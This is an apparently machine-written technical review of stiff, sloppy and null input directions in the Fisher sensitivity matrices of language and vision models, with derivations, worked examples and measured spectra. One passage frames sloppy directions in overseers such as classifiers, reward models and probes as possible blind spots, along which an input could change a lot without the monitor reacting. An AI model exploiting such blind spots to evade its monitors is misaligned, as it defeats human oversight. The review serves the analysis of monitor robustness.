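# Stiff and Sloppy Input Directions in Language and Vision Models

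## Sloppy models, and the step from parameters to inputs

In a mathematical model with many adjustable quantities, a stiff direction is a combination of small changes that alters the model's output a lot, and a sloppy direction is a combination of the same overall size that barely alters it. Physicists and systems biologists coined the terms for their models' parameters, the constants (such as reaction rates, decay rates and binding strengths) that they tune to fit the data. The same mathematics applies to the inputs of a neural network (the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt, or the numbers that pass between the network's layers). Developers use such networks to filter, score and monitor other AI systems, and an input change that barely moves a monitor's output might let something go wrong without setting off an alarm.

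The review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* credits the physicists Kevin Brown and James Sethna with introducing sloppy models in 2003. The classic example came a year later in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, where Brown, Hill and colleagues modeled how a line of rat tumor cells responds to two growth factors, proteins that signal cells to divide or mature. They fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports that the fit left every parameter with a 95% confidence interval spanning more than a factor of 50. Yet the model precisely predicted how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. The data had constrained the few combinations of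 parameters on which the predictions depend.

Researchers soon found the same pattern in quantum Monte Carlo calculations, particle accelerator design and insect flight, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues recount in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015). Researchers have since found it in models of whole economies.

### Fisher information and the long thin ellipse

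Fisher information measures this sensitivity. A noisy model predicts a probability distribution over outcomes, so two parameter settings give two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken over data from the first. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a small step δ in the parameters, D ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. If the outputs are numbers with Gaussian noise of unit variance, F = JᵀJ, where the Jacobian J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter.

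Every such matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvector's stretch factor is its eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues are stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are sloppy. A direction with an eigenvalue of exactly zero is null, meaning that moving along it does not change the output to first order. The response grows with the square root of the eigenvalue, so if one direction's eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another's, a step along it must be a thousand times as long to have the same effect.

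A case with two parameters shows where the imbalance comes from. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006) considered a mixture of radioactive elements and a detector that records only their total radiation. They used the logarithms of the decay rates γ as parameters, so a step in a parameter is a percentage change in a rate, and obtained a matrix whose entries are proportional to γᵢγⱼ/(γᵢ+γⱼ)². With two elements, the stiff direction is to speed up both decays by the same percentage, which makes the whole signal fade sooner. The sloppy direction is to speed up one and slow the other, because the two changes nearly cancel.

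If one rate is 10% higher than the other, the stiff eigenvalue is 881 times the sloppy one. On a graph with the two log rates as axes, the parameter pairs that change the signal by the same small amount form an ellipse about 30 times as long as it is wide. This ratio rises to about 280 if the rates differ by 1%, and the ellipse is nearly round if they differ tenfold. When the rates are equal, the sloppy direction becomes a null direction. The ellipse lies at 45 degrees to the axes, so neither rate is sloppy on its own, and changing just one clearly alters the signal.

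Waterfall and colleagues found that with twelve common radionuclides in the mixture, each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the last was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the first. They assumed the correct model and a complete record of the decay, so missing data cannot explain the spread.

### Sloppy and low-rank spectra

Whether a model is sloppy in the technical sense depends on its whole spectrum, the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, so a long thin ellipse is not enough. Gutenkunst and colleagues computed the spectrum for 17 published models of biological systems such as metabolism, cell signaling and circadian rhythms, with about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned more than six powers of ten. They were also roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no cutoff separated the important parameter combinations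 from the unimportant ones.

A low-rank spectrum does have a cutoff, where the eigenvalues drop from a few sizable values to zero or close to it. Three invented spectra of twelve eigenvalues each illustrate the difference.

| Spectrum | Eigenvalues | At least 1% of the largest | At least a millionth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, … down to 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Low-rank | 1, 0.8, 0.5, then nine zeros | 3 | 3 |
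| Sloppy | 1, 0.1, 0.01, … down to 10⁻¹¹ | 3 | 7 |

The low-rank spectrum has a definite number of directions that matter, but for the sloppy one that number depends on how small an effect one cares about. The largest eigenvalue in the bottom row makes up 90% of the total, so a measure of effective rank based on shares of the total would be near one and would not show the orderly tail of smaller eigenvalues.

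All three kinds occur in practice. Fitting a plane to a cloud of points, the simplest form of regression, gives a flat spectrum. A system with one very fast and one very slow process tends to give a gap. Exact zeros arise when some change of parameters has no effect on any prediction. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) treats exact zeros as a separate phenomenon.

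Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, points out that there is no single strict definition of a sloppy model. Waterfall and colleagues excluded products of random matrices, whose values also spread exponentially, because the spacings between neighboring values follow different statistics. Quinn and colleagues require only roughly even logarithmic spacing over several powers of ten. Their criterion is more workable for a layered neural network because the network's Jacobian is itself a product of matrices.

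The spectrum also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is a more serious difficulty. If a polynomial is written as a sum of powers of x between 0 and 1, its coefficients are sloppy because the powers have similar shapes and can substitute for one another. If the same polynomial is written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which are mutually perpendicular, all the eigenvalues become equal, although the predictions haven't changed. Even switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz alters the spectrum. *The Geometry of Sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) therefore defines sloppiness as a comparison between two measures of distance. One is based on how well two settings can be distinguished using noisy data, and the researcher has to choose the other.

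Transtrum and colleagues avoid choosing a yardstick for the parameters by studying the set of all predictions a model can make. For sloppy models, this set resembles a ribbon in many dimensions, much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. Relabeling the parameters does not change its widths. The yardstick problem returns for a neural network's inputs. A change in pixel brightness has some physical meaning, but the length of a step inside a network depends on how training happened to scale the network's internal numbers.

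### Whether sloppy parameters are identifiable

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that even large amounts of ideal data would often leave many parameters poorly constrained, and advised modelers to focus on predictions. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) disputed this in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, using the same 48-parameter cell model. They simulated 164,500 candidate experiments, which combined doses of the two growth factors with hundredfold changes in the amounts of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. A search that kept adding whichever experiment contributed the most new information needed only five to determine all 48 parameters, because each experiment was sloppy in different directions. Twenty experiments picked at random could not determine them all, nor could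 the twenty that were most informative individually.

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, distinguished sloppiness from identifiability. They examined six sloppy models and found that perfect data would determine the parameters of all six, at least locally. One of them, a chemical pathway with 16 parameters, stayed sloppy even after well-designed simulated experiments had reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7%. This can happen because an experiment that halves every axis of the ellipse makes every parameter better known but leaves the ellipse's shape unchanged, so the model is just as sloppy as before.

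The replies accepted some of this. A published *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* attributed part of the improvement to a greatly increased number of effective data points. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) accepted that sloppy and unidentifiable are distinct properties, but challenged the assumption that the model is correct. They built a more detailed version of the cell model, with 70 parameters, and treated it as the real system. They then simulated the five chosen experiments on it and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. A good fit would have had a squared error of about 7,000, but no fit got below 96,000. The parameters were still fairly well constrained, but the model had lost its predictive power, because details it leaves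 out affected the new experiments. White and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in real data on cell survival after radiation, where adding experiments chosen to constrain the parameters raised the estimated model error from 0.76 times the experimental noise to 2 times.

The objection is therefore correct by definition, and the reply is a good warning about approximate models. Sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, while identifiability depends on their size relative to the noise. Quinn and colleagues count the standard model of cosmology, fitted to the cosmic microwave background, as sloppy, yet all its parameters are well determined because the measurements are so precise. Likewise, a model is less sensitive to a sloppy input direction than to the stiff ones, but a large enough step or a precise enough measurement will still show an effect.

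### Holding the parameters fixed

A model's output depends on its inputs and its parameters. The studies above fix the inputs, which are the experimental conditions, and vary the parameters. For a trained neural network it is natural to do the reverse, since the parameters usually stay fixed during use and only the input changes. The Jacobian then contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Combined with a rule for measuring changes in the output, it gives a sensitivity matrix with its own stiff, sloppy and null directions.

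*Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) treats mutations as small changes in a cell's reaction rates. The Jacobian maps mutations of equal size to changes in behavior of different sizes, large along stiff directions and small along sloppy ones. The reaction rates are still parameters, but studying how a system responds to disturbances, rather than what an experimenter can infer, is closer to studying inputs.

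Evidence about parameters does not carry over to inputs, though, because the derivatives are different. Each image or prompt has its own sensitivity matrix, which researchers may average over a dataset. An input also has many null directions whenever it has far more dimensions than the output. A classifier that assigns probabilities to 1,000 classes has 999 independent outputs, because the probabilities sum to one. If it takes color images of 224 by 224 pixels, each image consists of 150,528 numbers, and at least 149,529 directions are null. The matrix is therefore low-rank, but whether it is also sloppy depends on how the remaining 999 eigenvalues are spread.

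Few researchers who study input sensitivity in neural networks use the words "stiff" and "sloppy", so describing their findings this way means translating their terms. They write about the pullback Fisher metric and the average gradient outer product, which are both versions of the sensitivity matrix; eigen-distortions, which are image changes along that matrix's eigenvectors; and metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response.

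The result also depends on the read point, the place in the network where the step is applied. For images, the obvious choice is the pixels. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so with a language model researchers perturb the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments. Most points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. Researchers can also perturb the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, but this tests only the later layers, and an input that would produce the altered activations may not exist. Someone who controls only the input therefore may not be able to use a sloppy direction found deep inside the network.

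Safety questions usually involve at least a model under oversight, such as an assistant that answers users, and an overseer that evaluates the model's inputs, outputs or activations. The overseer may be a person, a classifier that screens prompts, a reward model that scores answers during training, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations. Sloppy directions in the assistant are often desirable, since its medical advice should not depend on a stray double space. In an overseer, a sloppy direction is a blind spot if the changes along it matter, and harmless otherwise. The overseer's spectrum alone cannot show which it is, so one also needs to know how the assistant's behavior or a careful person's judgment changes along that direction.

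Three claims about inputs need testing.

1. Input spectra are sloppy. On this claim, the sensitivities of language and vision models spread evenly over many powers of ten, as those of the cell models do. A spectrum with a clear gap, or one made up mostly of exact zeros, would count against it.

2. Stiff directions reveal the features behind a model's behavior. The record for parameters is mixed. In an economic model called Mark-0, according to *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), the stiff directions point toward nearby phase transitions, where the simulated economy changes character. In their survey of 17 biological models, by contrast, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that eigenvectors often blend many parameters, and that even a stiff one can pick up arbitrary amounts of unimportant directions.

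3. Sloppy directions mark room for unnoticed movement. An adversary who edits an input, or a training process that pushes up a score, could then travel a long way while the overseer's output hardly changes. For this to be dangerous, something important has to change along the way, and the direction has to stay sloppy over a long step. The second condition is far from automatic. As Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, point out, the quadratic approximation is weakest in exactly these directions, and higher-order terms decide how far one can go before the behavior changes.

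## How the sensitivity of a model to its input is computed

The calculation starts from the sensitivity matrix G = JᵀHJ. The Jacobian J converts a small change in the input into a change in the model's raw outputs, and the output metric H measures how much that change affects the model's answer.

### From a divergence to a matrix

A classifier or language model produces raw outputs called logits, one score for each possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), where A(z) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

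*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is about steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations. The paper derives G from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The derivation has four steps when written in terms of logits.

1. If the logits change by Δ, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is D = A(z + Δ) − A(z) − Σ pᵢΔᵢ.
2. The first derivatives of A are the probabilities themselves. Its second derivatives form the matrix H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. So A(z + Δ) ≈ A(z) + Σ pᵢΔᵢ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.
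3. Putting this into step 1 cancels the first-order terms and leaves D ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ. H is therefore the Fisher information of the logits.
4. A small input step δ changes the logits by about Jδ. Substituting this for Δ gives D ≈ ½δᵀJᵀHJδ = ½δᵀGδ.

Step 4 treats the network as linear. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's curvature does not affect the second-order result. Curvature changes Δ by an amount of order δ². This change could affect D at second order only through a term linear in Δ, and step 3 removed that term. G is therefore the exact second derivative of the divergence at the starting input. The errors come from third-order and higher terms, which matter for longer steps.

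Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, write ΔᵀHΔ as the variance of the logit changes, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect, and changing the logit of a very unlikely answer has little effect.

Sensitivity also depends on the model's confidence. For a classifier with two classes, H reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. With the same Jacobian, the confident classifier is about 250 times less sensitive by this measure. For a monitor that raises an alarm when its logit crosses a threshold, measuring changes in the logit directly makes more sense. H is then the identity matrix, as it is for a reward model that outputs a single score, and G is ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the logit or score.

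The choice of H may not matter much for language models. Cavanagh and colleagues compared how well the Fisher metric and the plain distance between probability vectors rank small edits by how much they change a model's prediction. The Fisher metric was only slightly better.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two inputs and currently assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to its three possible answers. Increasing the first input by one unit raises the first logit by 1. Increasing the second input by one unit raises the second logit by 0.1. Neither input affects the third logit. The rows of the Jacobian are therefore (1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, 0).

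The relevant entries of H are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first answer, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, and −0.7 × 0.2 = −0.14 for the pair. Multiplying H by the Jacobian on both sides gives a two-by-two matrix G. Its diagonal entries are 1² × 0.21 = 0.21 and 0.1² × 0.16 = 0.0016, and its off-diagonal entry is 1 × 0.1 × (−0.14) = −0.014.

The eigenvalues are about 0.211 and 0.00066. The stiff direction is (0.998, −0.067), which changes almost only the first input, and the sloppy direction is (0.067, 0.998). A step of length 0.1 along the stiff direction causes a divergence of ½ × 0.211 × 0.1² ≈ 0.00105, close to the exact value of 0.00104. The same step along the sloppy direction causes a divergence of 0.0000033. The eigenvalues differ by a factor of 318, so a sloppy step has to be about 18 times as long as a stiff one to cause the same divergence.

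This model has no null direction. Adding a third input that raised all three logits equally would create one, because changing that input would not change the probabilities.

### How many directions can matter

The rank of G, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is the number of active directions, those that are not null. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes the rank of such a matrix as a count of independent local changes in the prediction. For a classifier, Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, give the bound: the rank is always smaller than the number of classes. (They call G the data information matrix.)

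For many overseers this limit is very low. A monitor that outputs the probability that a prompt is harmful has only two classes, so it has at most one active direction at any given input. The same is true of a reward model with a single score. Every direction perpendicular to the active one is null, so finding null directions in such an overseer is not evidence of a flaw.

In a language model, the rank is limited by a bottleneck just before the output rather than by the number of possible answers, since the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but computes all their logits from 768 numbers. A change to the input can therefore affect the prediction only by changing those 768 numbers. Cavanagh and colleagues state the bound as min(nd, D), where n is the number of tokens in the message, d the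 length of each embedding and D the width of the bottleneck.

The median message in the paper's dataset of messages to a bank's chatbot was nine tokens long. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers, so a nine-token message has 9 × 768 = 6,912 input dimensions. At most 768 directions can be active, so at least 6,144, or eight ninths, are null. For a message of 100 tokens, at least 99% would be null.

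But these directions are null only for the next token. Two prompts could both get replies that begin with "The" and then differ. The divergence between two distributions over whole replies equals the divergence for the first token, plus the average divergence for the second token given the first, and so on. Each term has its own sensitivity matrix, and the matrix for the whole reply is their sum. None of these matrices has negative eigenvalues, so they cannot cancel each other. A direction is therefore null for the whole reply only if it is null at every position in every reply that the model might give.

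Each token of a reply can add up to 768 active directions, so a nine-token reply could in principle leave a nine-token message with no null directions. Cavanagh and colleagues measured only the first token and left longer replies to future work. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) defines the Fisher information over whole answers, but restricts it to the most likely next tokens to make it computable. The large null space of a language model therefore applies to a single prediction, and it may be much smaller for a full reply.

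### Computing the matrix for large models

These matrices soon become impractical to write out. For one short message to Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the Jacobian of the logits has more than a billion entries. Liu, Du and colleagues say their full Fisher matrix has about 10¹² entries.

The software that trains neural networks can multiply a vector by the Jacobian without storing the whole matrix. A forward pass can compute Jv, the effect of one input step v on all the outputs. A backward pass can compute uᵀJ, the sensitivity of one combination of outputs u to all the inputs. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues note that computing the full Jacobian for one token takes one backward pass per embedding dimension, while a single product takes only one pass. Cavanagh and colleagues needed about 1.5 million forward products for each model, which took about five hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-0.6B.

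These two operations are enough to multiply any vector by G, because Gv = Jᵀ(H(Jv)). Wang and colleagues used this method on two models with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

- To get Jv, they moved the activation a tiny distance forward and then backward along v, and compared the results. This takes two passes through the remaining layers. Exact differentiation would need only one, but it conflicted with the optimized code that models of this size run on.
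- To apply H, they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens out of roughly 100,000 and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one.
- To apply Jᵀ, they ran one backward pass.

Wang and colleagues then used a randomized decomposition to find the leading eigenvectors of G. They first multiplied G by 70 random vectors. G stretches the stiff components of each vector the most, so the products lean toward the stiff directions and together nearly span them. Restricting G to the span of these products gives a 70-by-70 matrix, whose eigenvectors a computer can find almost instantly. They kept the top 50 directions. The procedure takes 140 multiplications by G, whereas assembling the Jacobian would have taken thousands of products each time the activation changed.

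The shortcuts work well for finding stiff directions but less well for studying sloppy ones. The decomposition finds the 50 stiffest directions but does not separate the other 4,046, so it cannot distinguish a sloppy spectrum from a low-rank one. Dropping the unlikely tokens also makes some directions look null even though they change the probability of a rare answer, and a rare answer may be what a safety test is meant to find. For a small model such as GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could form the whole matrix.

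Sometimes one number per input is enough. Liu, Du and colleagues used the trace of G, the sum of its eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average effect of a small step in a random direction. Computing it was 70 times faster than estimating the influence of context by sampling 256 contexts. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues kept only the most sensitive direction at the bottleneck. A single backward pass then scores the influence of every token in the prompt. Both summaries mostly reflect the stiff directions, so they contain almost no information about the sloppy ones.

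### Three definitions of effective rank

Effective rank reduces a spectrum to a count of the directions that carry most of the sensitivity. Wang and colleagues define three versions. The trace effective rank divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one. The participation ratio, which they call the participation rank, divides the square of the sum by the sum of the squares. The entropy effective rank treats each eigenvalue's share of the total, sᵢ, as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ). With twelve equal eigenvalues, all three give twelve.

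The table applies them to two of the invented twelve-eigenvalue spectra from the previous section. The low-rank spectrum has eigenvalues 1, 0.8, 0.5 and nine zeros. In the sloppy spectrum, each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before.

| Measure | Low-rank spectrum | Sloppy spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (nonzero eigenvalues) | 3 | 12 |
| Trace effective rank | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 1.2 |
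| Entropy effective rank | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The sloppy spectrum has four times as many active directions but a lower effective rank on all three versions of the measure. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to tell whether the remaining directions are sloppy or null.

Different definitions of effective rank can also give different values for the same layer. At one layer of GPT-2 small, the figures Wang and colleagues report correspond to an effective rank of about 18 by entropy and about 6 by participation ratio, out of 768. Numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

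### One input or many

So far, G has described a model's sensitivity at a single input. To describe the model's behavior over a whole dataset, researchers usually average some quantity across inputs, and the result depends on which quantity they average.

The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the average of the sensitivity matrices. For a model f with one output and a dataset of N inputs, it is M = (1/N) Σ ∇f(xₖ)∇f(xₖ)ᵀ. For any direction v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the gradient outer products of several outputs add up to JᵀJ. The usual AGOP is therefore an average of G with H set to the identity, and one can average JᵀHJ in the same way. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) points out that the definition works for any differentiable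 model, and the gradients can be taken with respect to a layer's activations instead of the original inputs.

Averaging over a dataset raises the limit on the rank. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) gives the limit for parameters as the number of data points times one less than the number of classes, and the same limit holds for inputs. A monitor with a single output, which has one active direction at each input, can therefore have up to 1,000 over a dataset of 1,000 inputs. Averaging is the only way for such a monitor to have more than one nonzero eigenvalue.

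A direction that is null in the AGOP is null at every input in the dataset, because the AGOP averages squared slopes, which can't cancel. A direction that is only sloppy in the AGOP can be much less sloppy at an individual input. With 1,000 inputs, the squared slope at one of them could be up to 1,000 times the average. The AGOP is therefore suited to finding what a classifier ignores in general, but altering one particular image without affecting the classifier requires G at that image.

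Averaging the Jacobians themselves is riskier, because gradients of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a model computes the square of its first input and ignores its second. When the first input is ½, the gradient is (1, 0), and when it is −½, the gradient is (−1, 0). The sensitivity matrix has a 1 for the first input and zeros elsewhere in both cases, so the AGOP equals that same matrix. But the average gradient is (0, 0), which makes the first input look null even though the model responds strongly to it both times. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, give this cancellation as their reason for averaging outer products.

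The average of JᵀJ equals J̄ᵀJ̄, where J̄ is the mean Jacobian, plus a term for how much the individual Jacobians vary around that mean. This term is never negative along any direction, so the mean Jacobian can understate the average squared sensitivity but never overstate it.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, checked how much this matters in language models. The Jacobian lens is a tool from Anthropic that uses a mean Jacobian to translate a model's activations into words. For each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they computed eight Jacobians per text on 96 texts, which included encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes. Each Jacobian ran from the middle layer to the last layer, one token ahead. They then compared the 100 largest singular values, which are the square roots of the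 eigenvalues of JᵀJ, and the corresponding directions. In plots of both, the mean Jacobian was unlike the individual Jacobians used to compute it.

Averaging Jacobians can completely change the shape of the spectrum. If the Jacobians all have the same steeply decaying singular values, but matched to directions in a different random order in each, their mean has a flat spectrum. For example, if one Jacobian has sensitivities of 1 and 0.01 to two inputs, and another has 0.01 and 1, their mean has a sensitivity of 0.505 to both.

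The AGOP also has this problem. In the same example, the two sensitivity matrices each have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, but their average has two equal eigenvalues of about 0.5. Squaring prevents opposite signs from canceling, but a direction that is stiff at one input and sloppy at another still has a high average sensitivity. To find out whether a model's spectra are sloppy, one should compute the spectrum at each input and then average the eigenvalues.

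Ostrow and colleagues show that the mean Jacobian's response to a direction equals the average size of the individual responses multiplied by two factors between zero and one. One factor measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and the other measures how consistent it is across contexts. The mean Jacobian is therefore useful for finding directions that have similar effects across positions and contexts. It is unreliable for identifying sloppy directions, because a small response may mean either that the direction has little effect or that large effects cancel.

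### The choice of ruler

The spectrum depends on the units chosen for the inputs, just as it depends on those chosen for the parameters. If the second input in the worked example is a distance in millimeters, switching to centimeters multiplies the second column of the Jacobian by 10, because each unit is then ten times as large.

| Unit of the second input | Eigenvalues | Ratio | Stiff direction |
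|---|---|---|---|
| Millimeter | 0.211 and 0.00066 | 318 | Almost all first input |
| Centimeter | 0.327 and 0.043 | 7.6 | A mixture of both |
| Decimeter | 16.1 and 0.087 | 186 | Almost all second input |

The model is the same in all three rows, and any particular change to its inputs causes the same divergence, but changing the units has made the sloppy input the stiff one. Only the null directions are unaffected, because a change with no effect has no effect in any unit.

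Rescaling all the inputs together does less harm. Wang and colleagues note that multiplying every activation by t divides G by t², which does not change the ratios between eigenvalues. But eigenvalues still can't be compared directly between models whose activations differ in scale. In the data of Cavanagh and colleagues, the median distance between two versions of a message that differed by a word or two was 1.26 for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.95 for GPT-2 small. For an edit of typical size, the same eigenvalue would therefore mean a roughly tenfold larger effect in GPT-2 small.

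One can make the choice of how to measure input steps explicit by defining the squared length of a step δ as δᵀRδ, where R is a matrix, and solving Gv = λRv instead of the ordinary eigenvalue equation. Each λ is then the ratio of vᵀGv, which measures the change in the output, to vᵀRv, the squared length of the step. The best choice of R depends on the question being studied.

Measuring changes in pixel values suits an adversary limited only by the total amount of change to an image. R is then the identity matrix, and using a brightness range of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 only multiplies all the sensitivities by the same factor.

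Whitening the data works well for studying how a model handles ordinary inputs. R is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, so one unit in any direction is one standard deviation of the data. Hui and colleagues used a simpler version for a climate network whose 2,162 inputs included temperatures, depths and ocean currents. They divided each input by its own standard deviation, which puts degrees and meters on a common scale but ignores correlations between inputs. Whitening is a sensible default for activations, which have no physical units. It is a bad choice for studying attacks, because one whitened unit is a tiny change in a direction where the data hardly vary, and the model therefore looks insensitive to that direction. An adversary has no reason to stay within the data's normal range and can take a much longer step.

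Perceptual distance is the right measure of an input change when the overseer is a person. Many small changes to the texture of grass can add up to a large distance in pixels without anyone noticing, while a faint line across a blank wall is obvious even though its pixel distance is small. R should therefore come from a model of human vision, so that steps of equal length are about equally noticeable. A large eigenvalue then corresponds to a change that the model reacts to much more than a person would, and a small eigenvalue to a change that a person would see but the model would largely ignore.

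## What the measured spectra look like

The first claim is that input spectra are sloppy, meaning that the eigenvalues at an individual input span several powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap. Testing this requires every eigenvalue at individual inputs. Four studies provide evidence, but only one computed every eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix. Wang and colleagues and Ostrow and colleagues worked with activations inside language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, started from the token embeddings, and Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, started from image pixels.

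| Study | Models | Read point | Where the effect is measured | Values obtained per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | One token's activations, four layers | Next-token probabilities (Fisher metric) | All 768 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | One token's activations, three layers each | Next-token probabilities (Fisher metric) | Top 50 of 4,096 |
| Ostrow and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-14B | One token's activations, middle layer | Last-layer activations of the following token (plain distance) | Top 100 of 2,304 to 5,120 |
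| Golden | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and others | Token embeddings | Final activations (plain distance) | Spectra of an altered Jacobian |
| Chung and Kim | 26 image encoders | Pixels | The encoder's output (plain distance) | Top 32 |

The four studies describe their spectra in other terms, such as anisotropy, power laws and low rank.

### The complete spectrum of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues computed the spectrum of GPT-2 small for 100 passages of web text at each of four layers. The eigenvalues fall by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred directions. The table gives the median for each layer. The participation ratios follow from Wang and colleagues' reported measure of how far each matrix is from being flat.

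| Layer (of 12) | Largest eigenvalue ÷ smallest | Entropy effective rank | As a share of 768 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 million | 18 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 6 | 71 million | 29 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 9 | 50 million | 117 | 15.2% | 33 |
| 11 | 49 million | 131 | 17.1% | 30 |

Sensitivity is concentrated in fewer directions at early layers than at later ones. The number of directions also varies a lot from passage to passage. At layer 9, the effective rank was below 39 for a quarter of the passages and above 151 for another quarter.

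The smallest eigenvalues are less certain. GPT-2's last normalization step subtracts the mean of the 768 activations, so adding the same amount to all of them before that step doesn't change the output. At least one eigenvalue should therefore be exactly zero, which would make the ratio in the second column infinite. The finite ratios must either leave out that direction or reflect rounding error. The drop of six powers of ten doesn't depend on these last few eigenvalues.

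GPT-2 small meets two of the three conditions for a sloppy spectrum. Its eigenvalues span a wide enough range, and Wang and colleagues describe a decay without mentioning a gap. However, the eigenvalues are too unevenly spaced to clearly meet the third condition. In an evenly spaced spectrum, the entropy effective rank is at most about 1.4 times the participation ratio, however steep the spectrum is. In GPT-2 small, it is three to four times the participation ratio. This check is rough because it compares medians, but a discrepancy this large means that a few very stiff directions have much larger eigenvalues than the rest.

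The choice of passages probably made the spectra look more concentrated than usual. To test a steering method on verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", Wang and colleagues kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of suitable verbs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They scanned between 44,000 and 166,000 passages for each type of ending and accepted a few hundred. If three tokens had all of the probability, G could have at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Where many continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a story, more directions could matter.

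### What the rank-50 approximation hides

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of about three to six, under 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions. But they computed these ranks from only the 50 stiffest directions. The effective rank of 50 eigenvalues is at most 50, reached when all are equal, so this method could not have given a figure above about 1.2%.

The published numbers limit how much the approximation could have missed. Each omitted eigenvalue should be no larger than the 50th, and Wang and colleagues report how much smaller the 50th is than the first. In the worst case, all 4,046 omitted eigenvalues are as large as the 50th. The last column gives the effective rank in that case, with the values of the retained eigenvalues chosen to make it as high as possible.

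| Model and layer | Largest eigenvalue ÷ 50th | Effective rank within the top 50 | Rough ceiling for the full spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 120,000 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 18,000 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 2,900 | 6.1 | 300 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 12,000 | 4.3 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 4,000 | 5.6 | 170 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 24 | 3,900 | 4.5 | 180 |

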